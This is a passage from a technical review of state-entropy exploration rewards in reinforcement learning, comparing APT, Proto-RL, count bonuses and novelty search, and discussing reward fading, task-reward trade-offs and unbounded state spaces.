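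Rebalancing is a more basic change, because entropy depends on how often the agent visits each region. Suppose the agent has visited one room 100 times as often as another, and the rooms are otherwise alike. The reward −log d would be larger in the less-visited room by log 100, or about 4.6. A perfectly balanced set would contain equally many candidates from both rooms, so the rewards would be equal. The agent would then be rewarded for finding new places but not for evening out its visits to places it already knows.

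In practice, the rebalancing appears to be mild. The chance that a prototype selects an image is proportional to e raised to the similarity between the two. If both vectors have length one, the similarity lies between −1 and 1, so the most similar image is at most about 7.4 times as likely to enter the queue as the least similar. Some of the benefit probably comes from the larger comparison set. In the new-region example, 2,048 randomly chosen candidates would miss the region only 13 percent of the time.

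| | MEPOL | APT | Proto-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where distances are measured | chosen state variables | 15 encoder outputs | 128 outputs, scaled to length one |
| Comparison set | all samples in the current round | random batch from the replay buffer | queue of 2,048 candidates |
| Source of those samples | current policy | recent and past policies | recent and past policies |
| Score for a state | log of the volume out to the k-th neighbour | log(1 + mean of distanceⁿ) | distance to the third neighbour |

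### APT on robots and Atari games

Liu and Abbeel tested APT on the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl), whose simulated bodies include a two-legged walker, a cheetah and a one-legged hopper. Each agent trained for 5 million steps without task rewards and then learned a task. APT learned faster and scored higher than both DrQ trained from scratch and the count-based bonus on every task, with three runs per method. Its advantage was especially clear on tasks with sparse rewards, such as jumping above a given height.

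On Atari games, the agent trained for 250 million steps without the game's score, then for 100,000 steps (just under two hours of play) with it. Researchers usually report results on these games as human-normalised scores, where 0 is random play and 100 is an expert human.

| Method, 26 games | Median score | Mean score | Games at or above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ, no pre-training | 26.8 | 35.7 | 2 |
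| SPR, no pre-training | 41.5 | 70.4 | 7 |
| VISR, pre-trained on skills | 9.5 | 128.1 | 7 |
| APT | 47.5 | 69.6 | 7 |

APT had the best median, while VISR, which learns features for adapting quickly to new rewards, had a much higher mean because it scored very highly in a few games. On all 57 games, APT's median was 33.4 and VISR's was 6.8, and APT reached human level in 12 games compared with 11 for VISR. The comparison with DrQ and SPR favours APT in one respect, because APT had 250 million extra steps that they did not. It supports pre-training where steps without a score are easy to collect, but it does not show that APT needs less experience overall.

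Liu and Abbeel's ablations, which removed or replaced one part of APT at a time, help explain why it works. When the reward used randomly chosen neighbours instead of the nearest ones, the median fell from 47.5 to 20.8, below that of DrQ without pre-training. With a fixed random encoder, it fell to 33.2. So the choice of neighbours mattered more than training the encoder, and even distances between random features provided a useful signal. Each variant had only three runs.

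Some of the benefit also came from the behaviour that APT had learned. In one test, the agent kept its encoder but started the task with new final layers in the networks that choose and evaluate actions. Its score fell from 2,827 to 1,725 in Ms. Pac-Man and from 2,615 to 1,755 in Alien.

The most direct evidence of coverage also comes from Ms. Pac-Man. Liu and Abbeel compared APT with an agent whose only reward was a constant positive signal for staying alive. After 5 million steps, APT had visited nearly 27 times as many distinct states of the game's memory as the survival agent. It also scored 687 without training on the score, against 364 for the survival agent and 307 for random play. The memory count doesn't depend on the encoder, so APT could not have raised it merely by stretching its representation.

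The 27-fold gain is strong evidence that the entropy reward makes this agent explore, but the comparison was weak because an agent that only has to survive has no reason to travel through the maze. The count of distinct states can also rise when only the ghosts move, since their movement changes the game's memory, and it doesn't measure how evenly the agent visited those states.

APT was less successful when exploration was easy but the task required quick adaptation. In *APS*, Liu and Abbeel tested it on small grid mazes where the agent had to fetch a key to open a passage. APT succeeded less often than VISR with one key, but did significantly better than VISR with two keys and two passages, which required more exploration.

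### Proto-RL in a maze and on later tasks

The simplest Proto-RL experiment took place in a U-shaped maze. A small ball started in one corner, in an area one sixteenth of the whole square, and the agent saw only images. During pre-training, the ball's visits spread from the corner until they covered the maze almost uniformly, and the prototypes spread too. Yarats and colleagues then placed a reward at the centre. Proto-RL found it within 200,000 steps, while the other methods struggled to solve the task.

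They also measured coverage on other DMControl bodies. They split the simulator's true states, which the agent could not see, into cells, computed the entropy of the states in the replay buffer, and divided it by the largest possible value. Proto-RL's curves rose above those of the other methods. A strength of this measure is that it doesn't rely on Proto-RL's own representation. However, it describes the experience gathered during training, and a late policy could visit states much less evenly than the buffer covers them.

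The main tests gave each agent 500,000 steps without task rewards and another 500,000 with them. Yarats and colleagues froze the encoder for the second phase and added a fifth of the exploration reward to the task reward, so the agent kept exploring. Across eight tasks with ten runs each, Proto-RL beat APT and random exploration on all eight and a curiosity method on seven. It also beat DrQ on six, although DrQ had trained on the task for a million steps.

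APT was at a disadvantage in this comparison. Yarats and colleagues had to reimplement it because no original code was available, and they froze its encoder, which the original method keeps training. They also pre-trained it for a tenth of the steps that Liu and Abbeel had used on DMControl. The results support Proto-RL for short pre-training with a fixed encoder, but they don't show which exploration reward is better.

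Two further tests show that both the representation and the continued exploration contributed to Proto-RL's advantage. Without the exploration reward in the second phase, Proto-RL did worse on every task tested, particularly those with sparse rewards, but was still competitive with the other methods. Without pre-training, it still beat DrQ but did worse than the pre-trained version. The same encoder also worked for several tasks, including ones where walking robots had to run or flip in either direction.

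### The Unsupervised RL Benchmark and longer pre-training

Comparing these methods was difficult because each used a different learner. *URLB*, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, tested eight methods with the same learner on twelve tasks, allowing up to 2 million steps of pre-training and 100,000 steps to learn each task. It names APT and Proto-RL as the leading methods after 2 million steps when agents receive the simulator's state variables. But on all four tasks for a four-legged robot (Quadruped), APT scored below both Disagreement, which rewards differences between the predictions of several models, and random network distillation (RND), which rewards errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network. On the walking task, APT scored 434, Disagreement 721 and RND 826.

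With images, curiosity (ICM) led overall. The table gives scores on five of the tasks after 2 million steps of pre-training.

| Task, from images | No pre-training | ICM | RND | APT | Proto-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, stand | 212 | 401 | 389 | 155 | 467 |
| Walker, walk | 141 | 274 | 321 | 35 | 297 |
| Quadruped, stand | 309 | 506 | 561 | 243 | 290 |
| Quadruped, walk | 151 | 231 | 294 | 122 | 138 |
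| Jaco arm, reach bottom left | 23 | 72 | 39 | 0 | 21 |

APT did worse than no pre-training on all five, and Proto-RL helped only with the walker. However, the APT result is not a clean test of the original method, because the benchmark's version trains its encoder to predict actions and their effects instead of by contrastive learning, uses 512 outputs instead of 15, and omits the exponent from the reward. *Behavior From the Void* itself refers readers to the benchmark's code for an implementation of APT, so many later comparisons may also use this version.

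Longer pre-training did not reliably help. In 9 of 18 combinations of method type, robot and input, performance on the later task stayed flat or fell as pre-training continued. With images as input, Proto-RL's score for making the walker run fell from 135 after 100,000 steps to 87 after 2 million, although its score for standing rose from 353 to 467. With state variables as input, APT's score on the walking task rose from 173 to 434 for the four-legged robot but fell from 888 to 759 for the walker. Yarats and colleagues had seen a similar fall in other methods on one walker task, though not in Proto-RL.

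*URLB* calls this potentially the biggest drawback of the methods it tested. It did not measure how widely the agents explored, so the falling scores don't show that coverage fell. An agent might visit more states and still learn a policy that is harder to adapt. The benchmark suggests that better fine-tuning could be part of the solution.

### Comparisons of 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use APT and Proto-RL mostly as reference methods and sources of data. *AMPED* (2025) instead builds on later skill-learning methods, including CIC and CeSD, and aims to balance exploration against learning distinct skills. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that must handle new tasks from images, using datasets that APT, Proto-RL and two other exploration methods collected. For collecting data, the replay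 buffer's coverage matters more than the final policy's, which suits methods that compare new states with past experience.

Papers also use the name "APT" for several different rewards. *CIG* (2026) applies APT to the internal state of a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and leaves out the exponent. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) scales the embeddings to length one and compares each with its 16 nearest neighbours in a memory of 2,048 embeddings, which makes its version closer to Proto-RL. Poor results for one version may therefore not apply to another.

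*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tests 24 exploration rewards, including APT, Proto-RL and state marginal matching, in DreamerV3, an agent that trains its policies inside a learned world model. It measures how well each agent can do a task with no further practice in the environment.

On 25 DMControl tasks with measurements of the robot's body as input, many methods matched agents trained on the task. Results were much worse in Craftax, a game about gathering resources and making tools, with images as input. After 5 million steps of exploration, many of the entropy methods that had beaten random exploration on the robots gave no benefit, and the best method of any kind reached 51 percent of the task-trained score. Curiosity rewards were the strongest group in both settings.

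The comparison tests how useful the methods are for later tasks, not how evenly the agents covered their states. All the methods computed their rewards from the world model's memory, so APT and Proto-RL did not run in their original form. But because the methods shared a learner, the comparison is better evidence than the separate studies of 2021. It gives little reason to choose a pure state-entropy reward for a game in which progress depends on combining earlier discoveries.

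Nearest-neighbour distances may still be useful there as part of a larger reward. Never Give Up, which achieved the best results on tasks of this kind, multiplies a bonus for states that are new within the current episode by a bonus for states that are new over the agent's whole life. It bases the within-episode bonus on nearest-neighbour distances.

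## What happens once coverage is as even as it can be?

Saturation can mean that the objective reaches its ceiling, that the reward signal fades to zero, or that the agent stops exploring. In a bounded environment the entropy ceiling is finite, so successful training eventually brings the objective close to it. The reward need not fade at that point, nor need the agent stop exploring. With the exact reward, −log d, the agent still receives a positive reward at the ceiling and has to keep spreading its visits to stay there. Many other exploration bonuses fade, and rewards based on nearest neighbours can behave either way, depending on which past states the agent compares with the current one.

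### The score at its ceiling

Suppose an agent visits 100 states equally often. Its state entropy is log 100, or 4.61 nats, the maximum for 100 states. Each state has a 0.01 share of the visits, so a visit to any of them earns a reward of 4.61. If the rewards stay fixed, every policy earns 4.61 per step, including one that stands still, so the agent gains nothing by changing policy. When the environment rules out even coverage, as on the hub, rewards differ between states, but while they stay fixed, no policy can earn more than the one that maximises entropy.

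The rewards, however, change with the agent's own visits. If the agent stayed in one state permanently, that state's share of visits would rise to 100 percent, and both the reward there and the entropy would fall to zero. How quickly the reward falls depends on which data are used to estimate d. If the estimate uses only data from the latest policy, it changes at the next update. If it pools a million steps of even coverage, 10,000 more steps in one state raise that state's share from 1 percent to about 2 percent, and the reward there falls only from 4.61 to 3.92.

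The agent doesn't always have to move within each episode. If every episode starts in one of the 100 states, chosen uniformly at random, a policy that never moves also reaches maximum entropy. In the three-state environment of Viteri and colleagues, every optimal policy picks a random final state and stays there. The agent must keep its visits varied when they are averaged the way the objective averages them. In a single endless run through states it can leave and revisit, this requires it to keep moving.

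Entropy also changes very little near its maximum. If half of the 100 states have shares of 1.1 percent each and the other half 0.9 percent each, entropy is only 0.005 nats below its maximum, and the effective number of states is 99.5. The rewards of the two groups still differ by 0.20. Training can therefore keep correcting small imbalances when entropy has almost stopped rising, as long as errors in the estimated rewards are smaller than these differences.

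### Bonuses that fade

A count-based bonus depends on the number of visits to a state, whereas −log d depends on d, the state's share of all visits. Under even coverage, the number keeps growing while the share stays the same. The table compares −log d with a common count-based bonus, one over the square root of the number of visits. The last two columns give the extra reward for choosing a state with half as many visits as a typical one.

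| Total steps | Visits per state | Count bonus | −log d | Extra count bonus | Extra −log d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 4.61 | 0.041 | 0.69 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.0041 | 0.69 |

Lee and colleagues argue that bonuses of this kind leave no exploring policy at convergence. The bonus they discuss is one over the visit count, so it falls even faster, from 0.01 to 0.0001 in this example. Prediction-error bonuses have the same problem in a deterministic environment. Once the model predicts every outcome correctly, the bonus is zero everywhere and has no effect on the policy. Where outcomes are random, some error remains, but the bonus attracts the agent to noise.

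They also argue more generally that a method that repeatedly computes a reward and then finds the best policy for it can't be relied on to end with a single exploring policy, because each round has a deterministic solution. This limitation isn't specific to fading bonuses. State marginal matching shares it and relies on a mixture of past policies to cover the target distribution. Their stronger argument is the contrast between a bonus that vanishes and one that lasts.

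Even so, a very small bonus can still favour less-visited states, because multiplying every reward by 0.1 doesn't change which policy is best. In the table, the less-visited state always offers a count bonus 41 percent larger than the typical one. A learner that rescaled its rewards could still use this difference. But if the learner also received a task reward, or a fixed bonus for random actions, the count bonus would eventually become too small to matter.

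Whether a count bonus can rank policies depends on how the designer adds it up. After n visits, a state has yielded a total bonus of about 2√n. Over a million steps, an agent that covers the 100 states evenly collects about 19,900, compared with 2,000 for one that stays in a single state. Both totals grow without limit as the run continues, but both averages per step approach zero. Viteri and colleagues prove that, for a count bonus in an environment with four possible observations, every policy has an infinite total and a long-run average of zero, so neither measure distinguishes between policies. Over a finite run of at least 64 steps, the same bonus does rank some policies above others.

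Reward curves from training confirm that exploration bonuses can fade. *RIDE* (2020) compared average bonuses in a maze of many rooms. The bonuses based on visit counts, prediction errors (ICM) and random network distillation (RND) fell to very low values early in training. RIDE's own bonus, which rewards actions for how much they change the agent's learned representation of its surroundings, was still higher than the others after 100 million frames.

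Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, found that the rewards from RIDE, ICM and RND all decayed quickly during pre-training on their grid environments. The count bonus fell more slowly, mostly in an environment with very similar states. The decline therefore depends on the environment as well as the formula.

C-BET is an exploration method that rewards rare states and rare changes to the environment. The reward is one divided by the sum of the state count and the change count, and the counts are reset at random moments to stop the reward from fading. The table shows how policies trained in a set of connected rooms behaved in ten environments without further training. Action entropy is scaled so that choosing actions completely at random scores 1.

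| Reward | Count resets | Action entropy | Tasks solved (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-BET | yes | 0.75 | 11.4 |
| C-BET | no | 0.99 | 1.7 |
| State counts | yes | 0.86 | 9.7 |
| State counts | no | 0.98 | 5.9 |

Without resets, the agents ended up behaving almost randomly. Parisi and colleagues explain that once all rewards are zero, any policy is optimal. The agents kept moving but no longer had a learned way of getting around. This is good evidence that fading rewards can damage an exploration policy, although resets weren't always better. When state-count agents trained in several environments, they solved more tasks without resets, but their behaviour failed to transfer to some of the test environments.

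The timing of the resets also affects which states the agent visits. Suppose an agent starts in A and can go either to D, where it stays, or to B, from which it alternates between B and C. If the counts return to zero at the start of every episode, B and C look new each time, and alternating between them gives more reward than staying in D, so the agent never visits D. Random resets let some counts carry over between episodes. Parisi and colleagues recommend a reset probability of at most 1 − γ per step. At γ = 0.99, that is an average of at least 100 steps between resets.

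Another remedy is to tell the agent what it has already visited. Creus Castanyer and Romoff (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, observe that count bonuses and state-entropy rewards both change during training, which makes them hard to optimise. They add the statistics that determine the reward, such as visit counts, to the agent's input. The same location with different counts then becomes a different state, and each state has a fixed reward. They report better exploration with both kinds of reward. The agent can use its history to head for neglected places, so it doesn't need a new policy each time the counts change.

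### Why nearest-neighbour rewards can last

APT and Proto-RL reward distance from other visited states, so it is less obvious whether their signals fade. The following argument gives a partial answer, but it is a deduction from the published formulas, not a measurement. It assumes that the encoder has stopped changing and that the agent covers a bounded space evenly.

APT's random batches and Proto-RL's queue both have a fixed size. If 512 points are spread evenly through a maze, the typical gap between them is the same whether the agent has trained for one million steps or ten million. Longer training alone therefore does not push the reward toward zero.

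If the agent instead compares each state with everything it has ever seen, the gaps do shrink, but often slowly. In n evenly filled dimensions, the distance to the k-th neighbour is proportional to the number of samples raised to the power −1/n. With a thousand times as many samples, it changes as follows:

| Dimensions the data fill | Fall in distance (percent) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 97 |
| 4 | 82 |
| 15 | 37 |
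| 128 | 5 |

How fast an all-data version of the reward fades depends on the number of dimensions the states fill, which can be far fewer than the encoder's outputs. Proto-RL's encoder produces 128 numbers, but the ball in its maze has only two coordinates of position and two of velocity. Its encoded states would fill at most about four dimensions, so the reward would fade much faster than if they filled all 128. In a grid world where the agent sees exactly the same view many times, the distance can reach zero once the comparison set contains k other copies of the view.

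The reward can also fall much faster than the distance. APT's published formula raises distance to the 15th power, so a 37 percent cut in distance, from 1.1 to 0.69, lowers the reward from 1.64 to 0.004. The full entropy estimator doesn't have this problem, because it multiplies the volume around each point by the number of samples. With a thousand times as many samples, each volume shrinks to a thousandth of its size and the product stays the same. The rewards leave out the number of samples because it is constant within a batch, and this omission makes the reward fade only when the comparison set grows.

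*Behavior From the Void* divides its reward by a running mean, which would hide most of the fading in any case. If all the raw rewards fell from 2 to 0.2, the average after division would return to about 1 once the running mean caught up. Even a mean over all of training would hide most of a slow decline. A reward that falls as time to the power −1/15 stays at 14/15 of its all-time mean, or 93 percent, while the inverse-square-root count bonus would stay at half of its mean. A designer can therefore make almost any bonus last by dividing it by its own average, so whether a signal fades is partly a choice about scaling.

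Two papers on nearest-neighbour rewards nevertheless say that the reward disappears. In one, *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration*, Seo, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced RE3, which measures distances between states with a fixed random encoder. RE3 normally compares each state with the whole replay buffer, and they expect its reward to converge to zero as similar states accumulate. That is plausible if the buffer keeps growing, but in their grid-world experiments it held only 10,000 samples, so only repeated or nearly identical views could have driven the reward to zero.

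Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *ELEMENT*, claim more broadly that the rewards of APT, RE3 and similar methods vanish in states the agent has already visited. They also object that these methods forget old experience because they use queues or subsampling. These objections are in tension, since forgetting helps keep a reward from vanishing. ELEMENT stores its history in a graph that links each state to its nearest neighbours, which makes it practical to search millions of states. Its long-term reward is therefore closer to the all-data case than APT's is.

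Few measurements of nearest-neighbour rewards late in training seem to exist, and a test by Li and colleagues comes closest. An agent explored a 20-by-20-cell maze in 700-step episodes, with only the long-term reward. They mapped the rewards after 5, 50 and 300 episodes. At episode 50, rewards were high in the deeper parts of the maze. As the agent went there more often, rewards fell along the way and rose near the start, and by episode 300 the agent tended to get trapped there.

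This agent had taken 210,000 steps, more than 500 for every cell in the grid, so the test extends well beyond first discovery. But its maps are hard to read as absolute rewards. Adding points to a comparison set can never increase the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, so the rise near the start probably reflects rescaling. The agent's behaviour is more informative, because it stopped exploring effectively even though the rewards still differed between places. Lasting differences in reward therefore aren't enough to keep coverage even.

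To counter this, ELEMENT adds a reward equal to the entropy of the episode in which a state occurs. Each episode starts with an empty record, so this reward doesn't fade as the agent's lifetime experience grows. On four simulated robots and a Mario game, the combined method visited more distinct cells than the other methods, and its lead widened during training. Li and colleagues think coverage grew more slowly with the other methods because their rewards vanished. The coverage curves fit that explanation, but ELEMENT also differs in how much it remembers, which could also account for its lead.

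The coverage results that Yarats and colleagues report for Proto-RL concern the period when coverage is still becoming more even. They don't show how large the reward was when coverage became even, or how the agent behaved long afterwards.

### Adding a task reward

If every step earns the same exploration reward, that reward doesn't affect which policy is best, as long as the task never ends or all episodes have the same fixed length. In a task that never ends, with γ = 0.99, a constant 4.61 per step adds 461 to the value of every policy.

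State entropy gives this constant reward only while visits remain even, and a task reward usually makes them uneven. Suppose one of the 100 states gives a task reward of 1 per step, the others give none, and the agent can divide its time freely among them. The agent maximises its average task reward plus β times the state entropy. The best share of time for each state is then proportional to e^(r/β), where r is that state's task reward.

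| Weight β | Time at the rewarded state (percent) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 |
| 0.2 | 60.0 |
| 0.1 | 99.6 |

At β = 0.2, the agent gives up 40 percent of the available task reward, and further training would not remove the loss. The combined reward is 1.10 in every state, because the agent visits the rewarded state often and the others rarely. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns more generally that lasting exploration bonuses can pull the trained policy away from the best solution to the task.

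A constant reward causes a different problem when the agent can end the episode. Most learning algorithms assign no value to anything after the end, even if a new episode begins at once, so a positive reward on every step encourages the agent to delay. With γ = 0.99 and an exploration reward of 4.61β per step, never finishing is worth 461β. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, an agent next to the goal gets a higher return by finishing only if β is below about 0.0022. With a time limit and no discounting, it would do best to wander until the last step and then reach the goal.

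*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, isolates this effect. An agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state and end the episode early. The agent does best to keep alternating if every reward is +1 and to leave if every reward is −1. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the preference for continuing "survival bias".

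Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, saw the same preference in an agent trained only on a nearest-neighbour entropy reward, in computer-generated mazes where reaching the goal ends the episode. They report that the agent learned to avoid ending the episode, and the path they show visits every reachable place except the goal. This behaviour suits the agent's objective but not a designer who wants it to find the goal. Similarly, in a game where death ends the episode, a constant exploration reward amounts to a reward for survival, the weak baseline that APT easily beat in Ms. Pac-Man.

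One solution is to give the end of an episode a value. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), a method for learning from demonstrations, treats the end as a state the agent never leaves and learns a reward for it. If that state gave the same reward of 4.61β per step as all the others, the agent would lose nothing by finishing, and the constant would be harmless again. The paper found that calculating this value directly was much less stable than learning it from added transitions.

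Subtracting the constant also works when coverage is exactly even. State marginal matching with a uniform target does this automatically, since its reward is −log d − log N, which is zero when all states have equal shares. When coverage is uneven, its average reward is negative because it equals minus the divergence from the target. An agent that can end episodes may therefore have a reason to stop while its coverage is still poor. Two rewards with the same best policy in an endless task can produce opposite behaviour when the agent controls episode length.

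### Reducing the weight over time

The usual remedy is to reduce the weight of the exploration reward during training. Seo and colleagues multiply RE3's reward by β₀(1 − ρ)ᵗ at step t. With ρ = 0.00001, the weight falls to 37 percent of its initial value after 100,000 steps and to 0.7 percent after 500,000. They found that this decay made performance more stable, even though they expected the reward itself to fade. They also tried ρ = 0, which keeps the weight constant. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise starts with a high weight and lowers it. When episodes continue after the agent completes the task, it also discounts future exploration rewards more heavily than task rewards, which helps prevent too much exploration.

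The shape of the schedule can matter as much as its end point. *CDE* (2025) compared schedules for an exploration bonus in language model training, where the bonus depended on how unlikely a response was under the model that produced it. A staircase schedule, which kept the bonus strong early and then removed it abruptly, worked better than a constant weight or a gradual linear or cosine decline. The gradual schedules seem to have weakened the bonus before the model had explored enough. This bonus doesn't measure state entropy, so the ranking may not carry over to robots or mazes.

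The bonus's starting weight also matters. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), agents in one set of tasks with a penalty never reached the goal in 20 million steps without an exploration bonus, but found it within a few thousand steps with one. A weight of 0.03 worked best. At 0.1, learning collapsed for both network designs in the settings that had responded most to the bonus. Removing the bonus entirely isn't always best, since Proto-RL learned its later tasks better with a constant weight of 0.2 than with no bonus.

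Decaying the weight on the exploration reward ends the drive for coverage only if there is also a task reward. During training without a task, halving the weight halves every reward and leaves the best policy unchanged. When there is a task reward, halving the weight shifts the balance towards the task, as in the 100-state example. However, the schedules in these studies depend on the number of training steps, not the agent's coverage. If the weight becomes negligible before the agent has found the rewarded state, exploration stops with much of the space still unvisited.

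## What happens when the space has no edge?

In an environment with infinitely many states, there may be no policy that maximises state entropy. With N states, entropy can't exceed log N, but on an endless line an agent can always increase it by spreading its visits over more states. A time limit or a discount factor puts an upper limit on entropy again, provided the agent can't travel too far in one step.

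### No best policy

Suppose the agent moves on an endless line of cells, where it can step left, step right or wait, and its score is the entropy of its long-run visits. If it walks back and forth over n cells and waits for one extra step at each end, it visits each cell equally often and scores log n. Doubling n adds 0.69 nats, and the agent can keep doubling it indefinitely. For any policy with finite entropy H, walking evenly over more than e^H cells scores higher.

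An agent can't cover the whole line evenly, because infinitely many equal shares add up to either zero or infinity. Some uneven policies have infinite entropy. For example, the agent can time its waits so that its share of visits to the n-th cell on the right is proportional to 1/(n · (log n)²), starting from n = 2. But an agent that stays at home in 99 percent of runs and follows this policy in the rest also has infinite entropy, so both agents get the same score.

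An agent that walks right forever finds a new cell at every step, but the long-run objective that Adamczyk and colleagues prefer is undefined for it. That objective requires a steady-state distribution, and the agent has none because its share of time in any particular cell approaches zero.

Continuous spaces have the same problem. A uniform distribution over an interval of length ℓ has entropy log ℓ, which grows without limit as ℓ increases. In n dimensions, doubling all distances adds n · log 2 to the entropy. The entropy also depends on the unit of length. A 10-metre corridor allows at most 2.30 nats if measured in metres, or 6.91 if measured in centimetres. Changing the unit shifts every policy's entropy by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.

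To have a maximum, continuous entropy needs a bounded region or some other constraint, such as a limit v on the mean squared distance from the start. Let p be the density of visits on a line and g a bell curve centred on the start with variance v. Then

KL(p ‖ g) = ½ · log(2πv) + (mean squared distance) / (2v) − H(p).

The divergence is never negative and the mean squared distance is at most v, so H(p) can't exceed ½ · log(2πe·v). The bell curve reaches this limit, which is 1.42 nats for v = 1 and 3.72 nats for v = 100.

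### How time restores a ceiling

An agent that moves at most one cell per step can reach at most 2T + 1 positions on the line in T steps. Its entropy is therefore at most log(2T + 1), which is 5.3 nats for T = 100 and 7.6 for T = 1,000. The Ant robot that Hazan and colleagues trained walked on an infinite plane, but the fixed length of its episodes limited how far it could get.

On the line, the agent can almost reach this bound by tossing a coin to choose a direction and then walking that way without turning back. If the starting moment counts as a visit, each distance from 0 to T gets a share of 1/(T + 1), split between left and right. The entropy is

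log(T + 1) + (T / (T + 1)) · log 2,

or 5.301 nats for T = 100, compared with a bound of 5.303. No policy does better, because distances can't be more evenly spread than this and the agent is always at the start for at least one moment. In a single run, however, the agent covers only one side of the line, for an entropy of 4.62.

An agent that steps left or right at random does much worse. Over 100 steps, its mean squared distance from the start averages 50, so by the bell-curve argument its entropy is at most about 3.4 nats. This is equivalent to fewer than 30 effective positions, compared with about 200 for the agent that never turns back.

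The bound is higher in more dimensions. In k dimensions, the number of positions the agent can reach in T steps grows roughly as Tᵏ, so a horizon ten times as long raises the bound by about k × 2.3 nats. The table assumes the agent moves on a grid, along one axis at a time.

| Dimensions | Positions within 100 steps | Bound (nats) | Positions within 1,000 steps | Bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
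| 1 | 201 | 5.30 | 2,001 | 7.60 |
| 2 | 20,201 | 9.91 | 2,002,001 | 14.51 |
| 3 | 1,353,601 | 14.12 | about 1.3 billion | 21.01 |

In two or more dimensions the agent can't quite reach the bound, because most positions within its range are near the outer edge of that range, and getting there takes most of the episode. In two dimensions with T = 100, the best possible score is 9.59, compared with a bound of 9.91.

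Discounting has a similar effect, even though the run never ends. At step t the agent is at most t cells from the start, so its average distance, weighted by the discount, is at most γ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 that is 99 cells. The geometric distribution has the highest entropy of any distance distribution with a given mean, and an agent that walks steadily in one direction produces this distribution. It is therefore optimal again to choose a direction by coin toss and keep walking that way.

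| Discount factor | Largest mean distance (cells) | Entropy ceiling on the line (nats) | Effective number of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 3.87 | 48 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 6.29 | 537 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 8.60 | about 5,430 |

On an endless line, the artificial time horizon that Adamczyk and colleagues object to is what gives the objective a maximum.

These ceilings can be very high. If every state leads to two new ones, as in a branching tree, about 2¹⁰¹ states are reachable within 100 steps and the bound rises to 70 nats. If a single step can lead to any of infinitely many states, there may be no ceiling even with a time limit.

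### Novelty search in open and closed mazes

The best policy on the endless line heads straight out and never returns, which is of little use to a designer who cares about something near the start. Experiments with novelty search found a similar problem. Novelty search is an evolutionary method that repeatedly mutates a population of controllers, such as small neural networks that steer a robot, and keeps those with the most novel behaviour. It measures novelty as a behaviour's average distance to its nearest neighbours in the current population and an archive of earlier behaviours. APT's reward uses the same idea for individual states.

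The original experiments on novelty search used a simulated robot in a maze with misleading dead ends. Novelty search described each behaviour only by where the robot finished, while a comparison search rewarded finishing close to the goal. A further experiment removed two walls so that the robot could leave the maze and travel across empty ground without limit.

| Maze | Runs solved by novelty search | Runs solved by rewarding closeness to the goal |
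|---|---|---|
| Closed | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 |

Opening the maze cut the success rate of novelty search from 98 to 5 percent. In the closed maze, a robot could reach new places only by learning to get around walls, but in the open one it could do so just by leaving in a slightly different direction. Rewarding closeness to the goal did about as badly in the open maze.

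The drop seems to have depended on how easily the robot could do something new without learning to navigate. The number of possible behaviours doesn't explain it alone. In another test in the closed maze, the inventors recorded the robot's position 200 times per run, so each behaviour consisted of 400 numbers instead of two, and novelty search still solved the maze about as quickly. This is strong evidence for one maze, but it doesn't show that every open space has the same effect.

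Other researchers report similar trouble. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) says that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains". *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) says that it can perform poorly when the behaviour space is vast or has dimensions unrelated to the task, and therefore adds a task objective to the novelty score.

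Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) later argued, in *Novelty search*, that in the long run novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling of the space of behaviours. An unbounded space has no uniform distribution, so this can only hold where the space is bounded.

Even in a closed space, the search can continue after reaching the edge. In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) ran novelty search for 1,000 generations in three bounded environments, including the closed maze and a robot arm pushing a ball. After the population had covered the space, new controllers still behaved very differently from their parents and soon replaced them. Recently visited areas had become crowded in the comparison set, so areas visited less recently counted as new again.

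Two further tests support this explanation. When Doncieux and colleagues instead rewarded distance beyond the region already explored, the population reached the borders and then largely stopped moving. When they restarted novelty search from a random population but stopped updating the comparison set, the new population never recovered its wide coverage. In a bounded space, a reward for going beyond the explored region can therefore run out, while a reward for being far from recent visits can keep the population moving.

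The archive may nevertheless settle. In *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, Wiegand found that a simplified version converges to an ε-net, a set of efficiently spaced points that leaves no part of the space far from one of them. The two results are compatible if the archive accepts only behaviours far enough from those it already holds. An archive whose points must be at least one unit apart can hold at most 101 points on a line 100 units long, but it could keep growing forever on an endless line.

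### Learning to reach everything within L steps

Theorists have also dealt with endless spaces by changing the goal. In *Autonomous Exploration For Navigating In MDPs*, Lim and Auer (2012) proposed that the agent learn to navigate its environment without rewards, a problem now called autonomous exploration. The designer chooses a radius L, and the agent must learn a route to every state it can reach from the start within that distance. It doesn't have to visit the states evenly.

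Gajane, Auer and Ortner, in *Autonomous Exploration for Navigating in MDPs Using Blackbox RL Algorithms*, explain that the agent needs the radius because there may be infinitely many states. It also needs a reset action that returns it to the start, because otherwise it could wander off or get stuck.

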